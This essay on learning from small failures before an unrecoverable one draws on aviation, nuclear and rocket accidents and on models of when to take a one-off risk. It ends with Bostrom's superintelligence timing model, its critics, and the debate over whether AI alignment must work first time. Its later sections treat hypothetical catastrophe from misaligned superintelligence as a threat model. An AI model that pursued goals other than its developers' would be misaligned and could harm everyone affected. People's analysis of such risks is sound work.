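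Bird-strike tests on engines show how hard it can be to make a test match real conditions. Engineers avoid frozen birds because they lose moisture when they thaw, and they run the engine at full power, which sounds like the harshest condition. In January 2009, an Airbus A320 hit a flock of Canada geese after leaving New York and lost almost all thrust from both engines. The pilots landed on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived. The geese weighed about 3.6 kg each, twice the weight of the heaviest bird required for the engines' certification.

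Investigators also found that birds can do more harm to the engine's core during a climb than at full power, because the fan spins more slowly and throws less of the bird outwards, away from the core. The FAA added a test at climb fan speed in 2023. The accident also showed that multiplying the two engines' separate failure probabilities overstates their protection against birds, because a flock can hit both engines.

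Nuclear plants have had the same problem with relief valves. According to Hunter, tests show that the valves open when pressure rises, but not that they close again after steam has passed through them, which the valve at Three Mile Island failed to do.

Downer accepts that imperfect tests serve engineers well enough for ordinary products, and quotes the historian Edward Constant's remark that "most of our stuff works most of the time." But he thinks small doubts about the tests become important when the required reliability is extremely high. Suppose tests suggest one failure in a billion uses, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that they left out a condition that makes the system fail one time in 1,000. That possibility alone adds a risk of one in a million, a thousand times the figure from the tests. More tests of the same kind would not reduce that risk.

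### Which methods depend on earlier accidents?

Building prototypes, testing to destruction and advancing in small steps can reveal an unknown fault before an accident, because engineers are watching a real machine. These methods need conditions close to real use and failures small enough to survive. Near-miss reports can also reveal an unknown danger, as they did with volcanic ash, but only if somebody recognises it.

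Simulation and precursor scores depend much more on a model of how things go wrong, and engineers have often learned from accidents that the model was wrong. Before Three Mile Island, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Defining and Analyzing Precursors* (2004), few if any reactor engineers would have believed that operators could fail to recognise a stuck-open valve, or would reduce the water supply when the reactor was short of water. An analyst who shared this view would have given the operators' mistake almost no probability, and any score based on that estimate would have been too low.

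Accident precursors could have shown that the Reactor Safety Study was too optimistic before any American power reactor of the type it covered had melted down. In March 1975 a worker at Browns Ferry in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and started a fire that disabled much of the safety equipment. In March 1978 faulty instruments at Rancho Seco in California misled operators while the reactor was losing its normal cooling. The NRC puts the chance of core damage at 40% in the first case and 30% in the second, which add up to 0.7 expected meltdowns. At the rate the study estimated, American plants would have needed 14,000 reactor-years to reach that total, and they had run for only a few hundred. Analysts calculated these probabilities after Three Mile Island, using what they had learned from it, so earlier estimates might have been lower. But even probabilities a tenth as high would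 have implied a meltdown rate well above the study's estimate.

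## What changes when the first failure cannot be undone?

After the Comet, Three Mile Island and Challenger accidents, people were still there to learn from them and change the designs. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that some disasters would leave nobody to learn from them, so people cannot handle them by trial and error. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that refusing to allow errors makes people less safe.

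### Bostrom's case against trial and error

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. Such an outcome would be an unrecoverable failure affecting everyone at once.

He argues that people developed their habits and institutions for managing wild animals, car crashes, epidemics and industrial accidents by trial and error, because these dangers have occurred many times. After an existential disaster, by definition, nobody could use the lesson. Nobody has ever witnessed one either, so people's fears and institutions are probably poorly suited to the danger. He concludes that waiting to see what happens, limiting the damage and learning from it cannot work, so people must foresee new kinds of threat and act against them in advance, accepting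 the moral and economic burdens.

The argument also assumes that lesser failures will not teach people enough about the final one. Bostrom addresses this assumption only in a footnote, where he grants that small meteors help scientists estimate how often large ones strike but says that most of the serious existential risks have no precedent.

Bostrom's first man-made example is the atomic bomb test of 1945. Some people feared that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. This was physically impossible, but only calculation could show that beforehand, because they feared the test itself. Bostrom still counts it as a risk, since people have to act on what they know at the time. In a later paper he compares this to a cave that may contain a hungry lion, which is unsafe to enter even if it is empty, because you cannot tell that from outside.

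That paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), discusses the difficulties more openly. Precautions would have to be good enough the first time, and Bostrom thinks few institutions can manage this consistently. Clumsy attempts could even increase the risk, for example if governments used speculative threats to justify aggression. He also warns that when analysts calculate a tiny probability of disaster, the chance that their analysis contains a serious mistake may be much larger. On his argument, people must therefore depend on advance preparation where they are least able to check it, and the records of reactors and rockets show that analysts often miss much of the risk.

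Ecologists had made a narrower version of the argument, about nuclear power, in *Fail-Safe vs. Safe-Fail Catastrophes* (Jones, Holling and Peterman, 1975). They wrote that nobody could now propose a trial nuclear plant in the hope of learning from its failure. They compared a disaster to finding the edge of a cliff by falling off it. The knowledge is useful for next time, but has little value if nobody can restore what was lost.

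### Wildavsky's case against "trial without error"

In *Trial Without Error*, a letter dated four days after the Three Mile Island accident, Wildavsky (1979) attacked the idea that people should try nothing new without a guarantee against mistakes. He thought the steam engine would have failed such a test. First models are rarely reliable, and people remove the faults as they gain experience, so fewer trials leave more faults uncorrected.

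His book *Searching for Safety* (1988) turned this into a general theory. Its chapter *Anticipation versus Resilience* defines anticipation as a central authority's attempt to predict dangers and prevent them before they do damage, and resilience as the capacity to cope with unexpected dangers once they have appeared. Resilience includes learning by doing and the spare resources and variety that help people recover.

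Wildavsky mainly argues that refusing a risk usually means accepting another. Reason's *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, a review of the book, gives examples. More people drive if needless precautions raise air fares, and people burn more coal and wood if a government blocks nuclear power. According to the website Contemporary Thinkers, Wildavsky also argues that banning a slightly toxic chemical with a long history of use may lead people to replace it with one they know much less about.

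Wildavsky also proposed a "rule of sacrifice", that a system as a whole stays safe only if its parts take risks. For example, when a company fails with a bad product, its competitors learn what to avoid. Short (1990), in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, accepts that some early risks are necessary for long-term safety but thinks Wildavsky goes too far. Public health improved partly because governments searched for hazards, which is a form of anticipation. Short also objects that the theory barely addresses fairness, since the people harmed by an experiment may not be those who benefit.

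### Where they disagree

The rule of sacrifice depends on the whole surviving the loss of a part, but Bostrom is concerned with losing the whole. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) accepted in *The Prophylactic Presidency* that if the slightest error could spread and cause a catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. Wildavsky's argument for learning by doing therefore still applies to airliners despite Bostrom's, but it does not justify experimenting with something whose failure is known to be final.

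Bostrom's and Wildavsky's advice conflicts when nobody yet knows whether a technology could fail in a way that cannot be undone. Bostrom would have people take precautions if such a failure is reasonably possible. Wildavsky, responding to similar demands, argued that people can imagine endless evils, and that guarding against all of them would use up the resources needed to cope with the ones that occur.

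They also differ on what to do when people know very little. Wildavsky preferred anticipation only when people could predict the danger and knew how to respond, and with an unprecedented technology often neither is true. He was probably right that anticipation works badly in those conditions. But if failure is final, resilience does not work at all, which leaves only imperfect preparation or not going ahead.

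Not going ahead can be dangerous too. Early rockets often failed, but Bostrom points out that any country with a space industry could build a defence against asteroids. Banning unreliable rockets would have left everyone exposed to the existential risk from asteroids. Wildavsky's point about the safety lost by not going ahead therefore applies even to existential risks, and it matters more when people face more existing danger while they wait.

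### The chance of never failing

Suppose a technology has a 10% chance of failing on its first trial, and this risk halves every 40 trials, roughly as it did in the early launch programmes. The expected number of failures over unlimited use is 0.1/(1 − 2^(−1/40)), or about six, which is many fewer than the rocket industry survived.

If any failure is final, every trial must succeed. The chance of that is the product of the individual chances of success, 0.9 × 0.902 × 0.903 and so on, which comes to about 1 in 400. The table shows how this chance changes with the starting risk and the speed of learning.

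| Risk on first trial | Trials needed to halve the risk | Expected failures if all are recoverable | Chance of never failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 5.8 | 0.25% |
| 10% | 10 | 1.5 | 22% |
| 1% | 40 | 0.58 | 56% |
| 0.1% | 40 | 0.058 | 94% |

The expected number of failures is roughly 1.44 times the starting risk times the number of trials needed to halve it. By this estimate, learning twice as fast helps as much as starting with half the risk. However fast people learn, though, they still face the starting risk on the first trial, and that is the whole risk if they take a dangerous step only once. Even if a single success removed all later risk, a technology that began with a 10% risk would have only a 90% chance of never failing, which is worse than the last row of the table.

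The table also overstates the benefit of learning. Launch risk fell largely because engineers found and corrected the causes of failures. A technology that has never failed has had no such corrections, so its risk may stay where it began, as the Shuttle's roughly did before Challenger. At a constant 0.1% risk of failure per trial, the chance of never failing is 94% after 58 trials but 37% after 1,000.

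A constant risk is the most pessimistic assumption, because people can also learn from minor faults and uneventful service, as the US Navy did with its reactors. But even steady improvement may not prevent an eventual failure. If the risk starts at 0.1% and follows a power law with a growth slope of 0.5, it keeps falling, but so slowly that the expected number of failures grows without limit. The chance of never failing is then 82% after 10,000 trials and 14% after a million. For a technology in constant use, people would need to know which curve the risk follows, and they can hardly learn that from a record without failures.

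### What survivors cannot observe

If a technology's failure had ended civilisation, nobody would be left to record it. History therefore includes only technologies whose failures left people alive to record them, which weakens the argument that a new technology will become safer with use because earlier ones did. This selection does not distort the accident rate of airliners, because there are always people left to investigate a crash.

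*How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* explains why the Earth's long survival does not show that planet-destroying disasters are rare. Even if they were very frequent, observers would still find themselves on a planet that had not yet been destroyed.

*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) uses a simple model to show that people underestimate the risk of a disaster when only survivors can look back and count past ones. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that disaster strikes half of 1,000 similar worlds, and that only one in ten of the stricken worlds has any survivors. Historians then exist on 550 worlds, and only 50 of those, or about 9%, have a disaster in their past, although the true rate was 50%.

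Wildavsky's reasoning is open to the same objection. Short quotes him as inferring that new technologies must bring more safety than danger, because society keeps getting safer as they arrive. But any society able to notice this trend has so far avoided a final failure, however likely one was.

Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that is easy to make, does enormous harm and has no effective defence. Nuclear weapons might have been a black ball if they had not required rare and expensive material. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that nobody can determine from statistics whether the urn contains a black ball until somebody draws one or the urn is empty.

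People can partly avoid the bias by using evidence that does not depend on their own survival. For instance, if cosmic catastrophes were very frequent, almost all civilisations would have arisen much earlier than ours, so our late arrival limits how common such catastrophes can be. That method works only for dangers unrelated to human activity. For a new technology, the best substitute is an understanding of how it works. We understand airliners well enough to know that no crash could end civilisation, without relying on the fact that none has.

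### How often would a failure be final?

In the survival arithmetic, every failure is final, but most failures of most technologies are partial. If only one failure in ten were final, the technology that starts at 10% would have a 56% chance of avoiding a final one. If one in a hundred were final, the chance would be 94%, and people would have about six recoverable failures to learn from.

Smaller failures would also usually come first. If each failure independently has a one in ten chance of being final, people have a 90% chance of surviving the first one. But the chance that at least one of the first five is final is 41%, so they could not count on many warnings.

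Some evidence suggests that societies can manage dangerous technologies without a catastrophe. In *Averting Catastrophe*, Morone and Woodhouse (1988) studied American regulation of toxic chemicals, nuclear power, genetic engineering, threats to the ozone layer and the greenhouse effect. Although they had expected to find that regulators had bungled the job, they found a fairly sensible set of strategies, such as limiting the damage a failure could do, erring on the side of caution, and testing rather than waiting for harm to appear. They acknowledge that the country may have been lucky, or that some of the harm had yet to emerge. A few decades without a catastrophe would also be likely even if the risk were, for example, one in a thousand per year.

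Burton, in *Thinking with Whitehead about Existential Risk*, objects that Bostrom's sharp line between terminal and survivable disasters encourages people to think of a catastrophe as a single event that either happens or does not, and to neglect the process that leads to it. The accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima support him, since both had long histories in which somebody could have intervened, although those chances are easier to see in hindsight.

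### Containing a failure

Engineers can also try to make a failure recoverable by containing it. Jones and colleagues call this "safe-fail" design, in which the designer expects failures and tries to keep the damage small, rather than trying to prevent every failure, as in fail-safe design. A containment building like the one at Three Mile Island, for example, limits the harm from a meltdown that has already happened.

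Biologists took this approach to genetic engineering. In the mid-1970s they paused certain experiments because they feared creating a dangerous organism. They later resumed work behind laboratory barriers, and for riskier experiments they used bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Morone and Woodhouse report that by 1988 thousands of experiments had caused no known health problems, but, as with the lunar quarantine, there may have been nothing dangerous to contain.

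Containment can greatly improve the odds. If a barrier holds 99 times out of 100, the technology that starts at 10% has a 94% chance of never having a failure escape. But this assumes the barrier is equally reliable in every kind of failure. If one failure in ten is violent enough to break it half the time, the chance drops to about 71%. The small containment buildings of some General Electric reactors had this kind of weakness.

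### When do small failures teach people about large ones?

Small failures are a good guide to large ones only if both have the same causes. Small and large meteors obey the same physics, so scientists can learn about one from the other. The dangers of a new technology may change as the technology becomes more powerful or more widely used, which is one reason to doubt that small AI failures will give enough warning of large ones.

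Even good measurements at one scale may not settle what happens at another. *Hypotheticality and the New Challenges* (Häfele, 1973) describes a dispute over cancer caused by the routine operation of nuclear plants. Scientists had measured the effect of radiation at doses of about 50 rem or more. Critics assumed that harm was proportional to dose, which implied about 120 extra cancers a year in the United States if everyone received 0.005 rem, one ten-thousandth of the lowest measured dose. Nobody could check this estimate directly, because 120 extra cases would be undetectable among the 300,000 that occurred every year anyway. Predicting a large failure from a small one requires a similar extrapolation, but from small to large.

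The harm also has to become visible before the technology spreads too widely. It took about 25 years to gather persuasive evidence against the pesticide DDT, and longer for lead and asbestos. If use of a product doubles every five years, it will be 32 times as great after 25 years. By the time people learned from the harm to a small early group, a far larger group would already have been exposed.

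Finally, the repairs people make after small failures have to reduce the risk of large ones. In nuclear power, incidents became rarer after Chernobyl, but the largest losses did not shrink. After each small failure, people would have to ask what had kept it small and test whether that safeguard would also hold in a much larger one.

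## How does learning by doing change the best time to take a one-off risk?

People who can take a dangerous step only once must do all their preparation beforehand. This seems to favour waiting as long as possible, unless the step would remove some other threat, as building a defence against asteroids would. In that case waiting is dangerous too. The background hazard is the yearly risk that continues until they take the step.

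### The basic model

Let h be the background hazard, and let r(t) be the chance that the step ends in catastrophe if people take it after t years of preparation. If a successful step ends the background hazard, the chance of surviving both the wait and the step is

S(t) = e^(−ht) · (1 − r(t)).

If preparation reduces the risk at a constant proportional rate k, so that r(t) = r₀·e^(−kt), the chance of success, 1 − r, grows at the proportional rate kr/(1 − r). Waiting is worthwhile while this rate exceeds h, so the best time to take the risk is when the two are equal, at r = h/(h + k).

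If the background hazard is 1% a year and the one-off risk falls at 10% a year, the best time to take the risk is when it has fallen to 1/11, or about 9%. A risk that starts at 50% takes 17 years to fall that far. People who wait until then have a 77% overall chance of survival, compared with 50% if they take the risk at once.

The starting risk affects only how long they should wait. If it were 90%, they should wait six years longer and then accept the same 9% risk. Going ahead five years too early or too late lowers the chance of survival by less than two percentage points.

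Binder published a model of this kind for superintelligent AI in 2021. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) describes it as a trade-off between the risk that builds up while people wait and the one-off risk of the transition. In Binder's model, the best time is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard, the condition derived above.

The answer depends heavily on what people count as a loss, because that determines h. The table uses the same 50% starting risk and 10% rate of progress.

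| Background hazard per year | A loss that might have this rate | Risk to accept | Years to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | human extinction (an illustrative guess) | 1% | 39 |
| 1% | the collapse of a country (also a guess) | 9% | 17 |
| 2.5% | the death of a person with 40 years left to live | 20% | 9 |

People who agree about how dangerous the step is can therefore disagree by decades about when to take it. If several of them can take it, the one with the highest background hazard will go first and decide the timing for everyone.

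The model also assumes that the background hazard never goes away by itself. Anyone who waits forever is then certain to die of it, so taking the step eventually is always better than never taking it, however dangerous the step is. If people could remove the hazard in some safer way, they might do better never to take the step.

### When preparation cannot remove all the risk

The basic model assumes that enough preparation can make the risk as small as people like. The record of rockets suggests otherwise, since about a quarter of new launch systems failed on their first flight after years of work on the ground. Suppose that a part f of the risk comes from faults that only the real system can reveal, and call it the floor. Preparation then reduces only the part above the floor:

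r(t) = f + (r₀ − f)·e^(−kt).

The best time to go ahead is now when r = (h + kf)/(h + k). With a floor of 20% and the other numbers as before, people should go ahead after about 14 years, at a risk of 27%. They wait less and accept a higher risk than they would without a floor, because each year of preparation reduces the risk by less while the background hazard stays the same. Their chance of survival falls from 77% to 63%. If the floor were 45% or higher, they should not wait at all.

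People who did not know about the floor would follow the basic model and go ahead after 17 years, expecting a 9% risk but facing one of about 25%. Even so, their chance of survival would be only about a quarter of a percentage point lower than if they had known about the floor and gone ahead at the best time. Knowing about the floor therefore hardly helps people choose the date, and is useful mainly as a reason to look for a way to lower the floor or for an alternative to the step.

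### Building the system before using it

One way to lower the floor is to build the real system and study it before anyone depends on it. Suppose the system exists from year 5, when the risk is still 38%. Studying it exposes the faults that made up the floor, and the risk then falls at 50% a year. The best time to use the system is near year 11, when the risk is about 2%.

| What people can do | Best time | Risk at that time | Chance of surviving the wait and the step |
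|---|---|---|---|
| prepare against all of the risk | year 17 | 9% | 77% |
| prepare against all but a 20% floor | year 14 | 27% | 63% |
| study the real system from year 5 | year 11 | 2% | 88% |

In this example, people should also build the system as early as they can. If it existed from the start, they could use it after six and a half years with a 92% chance of survival.

This assumes that a system nobody has put to use is harmless. If its existence added 5% a year to the background hazard, people should study it for only two and a half years and then accept an 11% risk. Their chance of survival would be 73%, still better than the 63% they would have without a system to study. Whether developers could study a very capable AI system that safely is a separate question.

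### Bostrom's model of superintelligence

Bostrom applies this kind of reasoning to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and to artificial general intelligence (AGI), the broadly capable AI that would lead to it. He compares developing superintelligence to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence that did what people wanted could cure most of what kills them.

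He first compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If superintelligence reduced everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, people would live another 1,400 years on average. In that case, launching would increase average life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97%. If people gained only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

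The calculation uses averages, so it gives the same result for a 96% chance that everyone dies as for the certain death of 96% of people in exchange for very long lives for the rest. Many people who might consider the gamble would refuse the exchange, which suggests they care about something the average leaves out.

Bostrom then adds the option of waiting while safety work reduces the risk. The background hazard is ordinary mortality, at 2.5% a year, so his results are close to the last row of the first table above. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay is 9.4 years. If it falls by 50% a year, the risk soon becomes small and the best delay is 3.9 years. If it falls by only 1% a year, waiting gains so little that people should launch at once, despite the 50% risk.

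Three other sets of assumptions about what people value change the delay by less than three years. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the delay rises from 9.4 years to 11.3. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, the delay falls to 6.7 years. If people also care less about each extra year the longer they live, it rises to 8.4 years, and they launch at a risk of about 21%.

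### The safety windfall

In the fuller version of the model, safety work speeds up once AGI exists, because researchers can study the real system and use it to help them. Bostrom calls this gain a "safety windfall". The gain soon shrinks because researchers solve the easiest problems first. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* covers eight scenarios, which differ in how long it takes to reach AGI and in the rate of progress in some phases.

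| Phase | Length | Fall in risk per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1: before AGI exists | 0 to 20 years | 5% or 10% |
| 2a: first study of the real system | about 4 months | 70% |
| 2b: continued fast progress | 1 year | 25% |
| 2c: slower progress | 5 years | 5% or 10% |
| 2d: fundamental research | no end | 2% |

If AGI exists from the start and the starting risk is 50%, the best pause is about 16 months when the risk falls by 5% a year in phase 2c, and 4.1 years when it falls by 10%. Based on the yearly rates in the table, the risk after 16 months is still 26%. At a starting risk of 5%, the best pause is under four months in both cases, and at 80% it is a little over six years.

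These lengths mostly follow from Bostrom's assumptions. The pauses of 4 months, 16 months and 6.3 years each end exactly when a phase ends, because progress suddenly slows then. His finding that a short pause is often best therefore depends on his assumption that the windfall is short. He chose the phases to illustrate the idea and did not derive them from any record of safety work.

If people can also speed up the first phase, they should often do so. Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario, AGI would normally take five years and the starting risk is 50%. The best plan is to build AGI at once, pause for 16 months and launch 3.7 years before AGI would otherwise have existed. At the model's rates, this means accepting a 26% risk instead of 20% to avoid five years of ordinary deaths.

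If medicine reduced the death rate to one in 1,400 a year without AGI, the recommended pause for AGI that exists from the start would grow from 16 months to 6.3 years. With a discount rate of 1.5% instead of 3%, it would grow to almost 15 years.

Bostrom also warns that governments could carry out a pause badly. If they paused too early, people might conclude that it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. Computer hardware could keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced dangerously fast afterward. He says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

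### Tests instead of a fixed date

People do not know the starting risk, so Bostrom also adds tests to the model. The risk when AGI first exists is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. Researchers run a new test each time their work has reduced the risk by another fifth, and the system fails it with a probability equal to its current risk. After each result, people decide whether to launch or keep working, rather than fixing a launch date in advance.

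The tests can make people either more or less cautious. In one scenario they delay the average launch from 3.9 years to 5.1 and reduce the average risk at launch from 23% to 21%. In another they bring the average launch forward by two years and raise the risk from 15% to 17%, because people launch systems early if they keep passing. People are better off with the tests in every scenario, but the largest reduction in risk is less than four percentage points.

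The gains are small partly because each test provides little information. A system with a 10% risk passes 90% of the time and one with a 20% risk passes 80% of the time, so it would take many tests to tell them apart. Bostrom also assumes that the tests are unbiased. Engineers have often run tests that were wrong in a consistent direction, and repeating such a test makes people more confident in the wrong answer. De Havilland, for example, accidentally strengthened its Comet cabin before testing it for fatigue.

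### Whose interests count?

Bostrom counts only the interests of people who are alive today, and says so in the paper's subtitle. He leaves the question of what would be best if future generations also counted for later work. Whose interests to count matters more than any other choice in the model. Ordinary deaths do not threaten humanity's survival, so anyone who cares mainly about that survival should use the much lower hazard of extinction. In the first table above, this would change the best wait from 9 years to 39 and the accepted risk from 20% to 1%.

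Bostrom's earlier work also supports this conclusion. In a footnote, he recalls a 2003 paper in which he showed that even very long delays can be best for humanity as a whole if they make extinction less likely.

People alive today also have different interests. Someone who is old or seriously ill has a much higher background risk of death than a healthy child, and so has more reason to want an early launch.

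In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström sharply criticises the paper. He holds Bostrom responsible for publishing this half of the analysis first, because policymakers may act on it before the other half exists. He considers it unfair that Bostrom can shield a reckless conclusion by replying that he was only working out what one point of view implies. He also objects that the model measures how long and how well people live but largely ignores their other preferences. He thinks most people would refuse even a 1% chance of being killed in an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000.

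His third objection is that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone took such a risk. The lack of consent weakens the comparison with surgery, because a patient normally decides whether to have the operation, whereas the developers of a superintelligence would decide for everyone.

Häggström is right that the paper recommends launching at once in some cases with a 95% risk, but it does so only in the simpler versions of the model and when safety work makes no progress or almost none. With no progress and a 3% discount rate, it recommends never launching. His objections about preferences and consent are harder to answer, because changing the model's numbers would not resolve them.

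### Is a late pause better than an early one?

Bostrom's advice to hurry and then pause assumes that safety work becomes much more productive once the system exists, and that the system does little harm while people study it. Gan (2026) examines both assumptions in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. Gan models the 18 months in which AI might go from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost everything, and asks when a 12-month pause would do the most good.

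The model distinguishes between the danger of keeping an AI system of a given capability in use, which grows every month, and the danger of each advance to a more capable system. A pause stops only the danger from new advances. The starting figures come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In its worked example, development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Gan stresses that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces such a risk.

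| How safety research changes over the 18 months | Best time to start the pause | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| no change | at once | 15% |
| becomes three times as productive | at once | about 15% |
| half of early knowledge becomes useless | month 2 | about 31% |
| both | month 9 | 27% |

Waiting a long time before pausing is best only if both changes happen, and even then it gains just three percentage points over pausing at once. If the way safety research works doesn't change, a pause that starts after about month 17 makes things worse. By then the existing system is so dangerous that staying at that stage adds a lot of risk, and little development remains for new safety knowledge to make safer.

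Bostrom and Gan differ mainly over the size of the windfall. In Gan's example, research becomes three times as productive, while in Bostrom's scenarios, risk starts falling by 70% a year instead of 5% or 10%. If the windfall is as large as Bostrom assumes, it may make sense to hurry to reach it, as long as the finished system is safe to keep.

### What the historical record suggests about the curve

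Models of timing usually assume that safety work reduces risk smoothly. One example is *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models two countries racing to build AGI. It assumes that the chance of getting AI to pursue its developers' goals starts near zero and rises with research time at a fixed learning rate.

The Shuttle's risk changed in steps, mostly after accidents and damaging flights, and once it rose. On a curve made of steps, the rule for the basic model can go badly wrong. Between steps the risk is not falling at all, so k is zero, and the rule implies that people should go ahead at once. They should instead compare going ahead now with going ahead after the next step. Waiting T years for the risk to drop from r₁ to r₂ is worthwhile if

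e^(−hT)·(1 − r₂) > 1 − r₁.

With a background hazard of 1% a year, it would be worth waiting up to 29 years for the risk to drop from 40% to 20%, but only about 5 years for it to drop from 10% to 5%. While the risk is flat, however, people can't tell whether a large improvement is a year away or the risk is already as low as it will get.

Many of the Shuttle's safety improvements also followed the loss of Challenger or Columbia, and someone facing a one-off risk can't learn from a disaster in that way. The change to the boosters' nose caps is more encouraging because it followed a flight that landed safely.

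Prototypes provide the best historical support for a safety windfall. Engineers found serious faults in both the Navy's land-based reactor and the Comet cabin in the water tank soon after running them under realistic conditions. Nobody measured how much the overall risk fell, though, so these cases support the shape of Bostrom's curve but not his 70% figure.

They also suggest that the time spent preparing is a poor measure of how well prepared people are. The makers of the Hubble telescope, for example, missed the fault in its mirror despite years of delay. Risk falls with time only if people use the time to run informative tests, so two pauses of the same length could have very different effects.

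The evidence for a floor comes from faults that appeared only in service, but preparation could have caught many of them. Better ground tests could have revealed Falcon 9's weak struts and the first Ariane 5's software fault, whereas the Aloha 737's rivet cracks probably needed years of service to appear. In practice the floor consists mostly of faults that would have been caught by tests nobody thought to run, and it is lower when people can imitate real use more closely. A floor of 20% is plausible for a new rocket, which nobody can fly without launching it, but the Navy's reactors must have had a much lower one.

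### When failures are recoverable

Learning by doing favours going ahead early when people can survive the failures and learn from them. For example, *The Enemy of Good* (2017), a RAND study by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, compared allowing driverless cars on the road when they were just 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were nearly perfect.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) sets out two of their 500 scenarios:

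| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety when introduced | 10% better than human drivers | nearly perfect |
| Cars become nearly perfect | 2035 | by 2040 |
| Cars drive 80% of all miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Early introduction saved more lives over the long term in every scenario, and over the short term in most. Part of the reason is that the cars' software improves as they drive more miles in more varied conditions. But replacing human drivers sooner accounts for most of the extra half a million lives saved in the table, as more than 37,000 people were dying on American roads each year. Learning contributes less because early introduction makes the cars nearly perfect at most five years sooner.

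Introducing self-driving cars early looks so good partly because they start out safer than the drivers they replace, so they reduce the total danger from the first day, before anyone has learned anything. In the basic model, by contrast, people accept a large immediate risk to escape a much smaller yearly one. A bad crash also leaves everyone else able to correct the software in all the other cars.

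The RAND model calculates deaths from the user's assumptions, including how fast the cars will improve and how many people will buy them. Regulators couldn't easily confirm that a car was 10% safer before allowing it on the road. Kalra and Paddock showed that test driving alone can't establish that a car's death rate is 10% lower. Kalra also warned that a public backlash after one crash could stop the whole industry and lead to more deaths than waiting would have. She thought the right time was probably somewhere between the two policies.

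According to the RAND study, waiting leads to few additional deaths only if the cars can improve quickly without being in wide use. Waymo's experience suggests that they can. Its fleet is tiny compared with the number of cars on American roads, yet Waymo reports 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections, and 92% fewer with pedestrians, than it would expect from human drivers covering the same distance. The reduction is smaller for rear-end collisions, at 44%. However, Waymo did learn from a small amount of service on public roads, which neither of RAND's two policies includes.

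Economists have studied this middle course in general terms. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) points out that the best pace of adoption in their models depends on how people learn about a technology's dangers. People should adopt the technology gradually if they learn simply as time passes, but should generally adopt it faster if they learn from adopting it.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine learning from use with learning from waiting and assume that nobody can reverse an increase in scale. A company decides how fast to expand, but it may gain more than society does if the technology is good and suffer less if it is bad. They prove that a regulator who does not know what the company has learned can protect society best with an adjustable speed limit, which caps how far the company may expand in each period and changes as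 evidence arrives.

For driverless cars, that could mean letting a company expand from one city to five only after its injury rate in the first city had stayed low. The regulator would learn from a few hundred cars, while a mistake could still harm only a few people. But people can't try a one-off step on a small scale first.

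## Can AI developers learn from small failures before an unrecoverable one?

AI researchers disagree about whether building superintelligence would be a one-off step of this kind. Developers already release AI systems to many millions of people, see them go wrong and correct the next version, much as aircraft makers did. The dispute is over how much those corrections will help once a system is powerful enough for a failure to be unrecoverable.

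### The argument that alignment must work first time

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that people have only one real try at aligning a superintelligence. Developers can experiment on systems too weak to kill everyone, but what they learn has to work on the first system strong enough to do so. The book compares this with space probes, which nobody can reach after launch, and with nuclear reactors, where a small mistake can grow faster than operators can respond.

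A system for correcting mistakes can't fix a mistake that disables it. One of Yudkowsky's two examples from space in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) is the Viking 1 Mars lander, which NASA designed so that engineers could correct its software by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery, and it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could then receive no further corrections, and NASA never regained contact.

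In 1993 NASA lost the Mars Observer probe three days before it was due to enter orbit. Investigators' best guess was that fuel vapours had leaked past a valve during eleven months of weightlessness and exploded when the engine restarted. The engineers understood the physics and had experience from earlier probes, but no test on Earth could reproduce those conditions exactly. Yudkowsky argues that the change from weak AI to superintelligence will be much greater than the change from a test chamber to space, and that developers understand their systems far less well than NASA understood its probes.

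Yudkowsky does not think the problem is unsolvable. In his earlier essay *AGI Ruin*, he says that ordinary science could solve it with 100 years and unlimited retries. His examples are a selected sample, just as famous successes are. Viking 1 landed safely and worked for six years before a faulty update ended its mission.

### The argument for gradual use

OpenAI has long defended iterative deployment, the practice of releasing a series of increasingly capable systems and learning from each. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), it said that deploying weaker versions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) first would minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios. Two years later, in *How we think about safety and alignment*, it said it no longer expected AGI to arrive in a single leap, and saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems.

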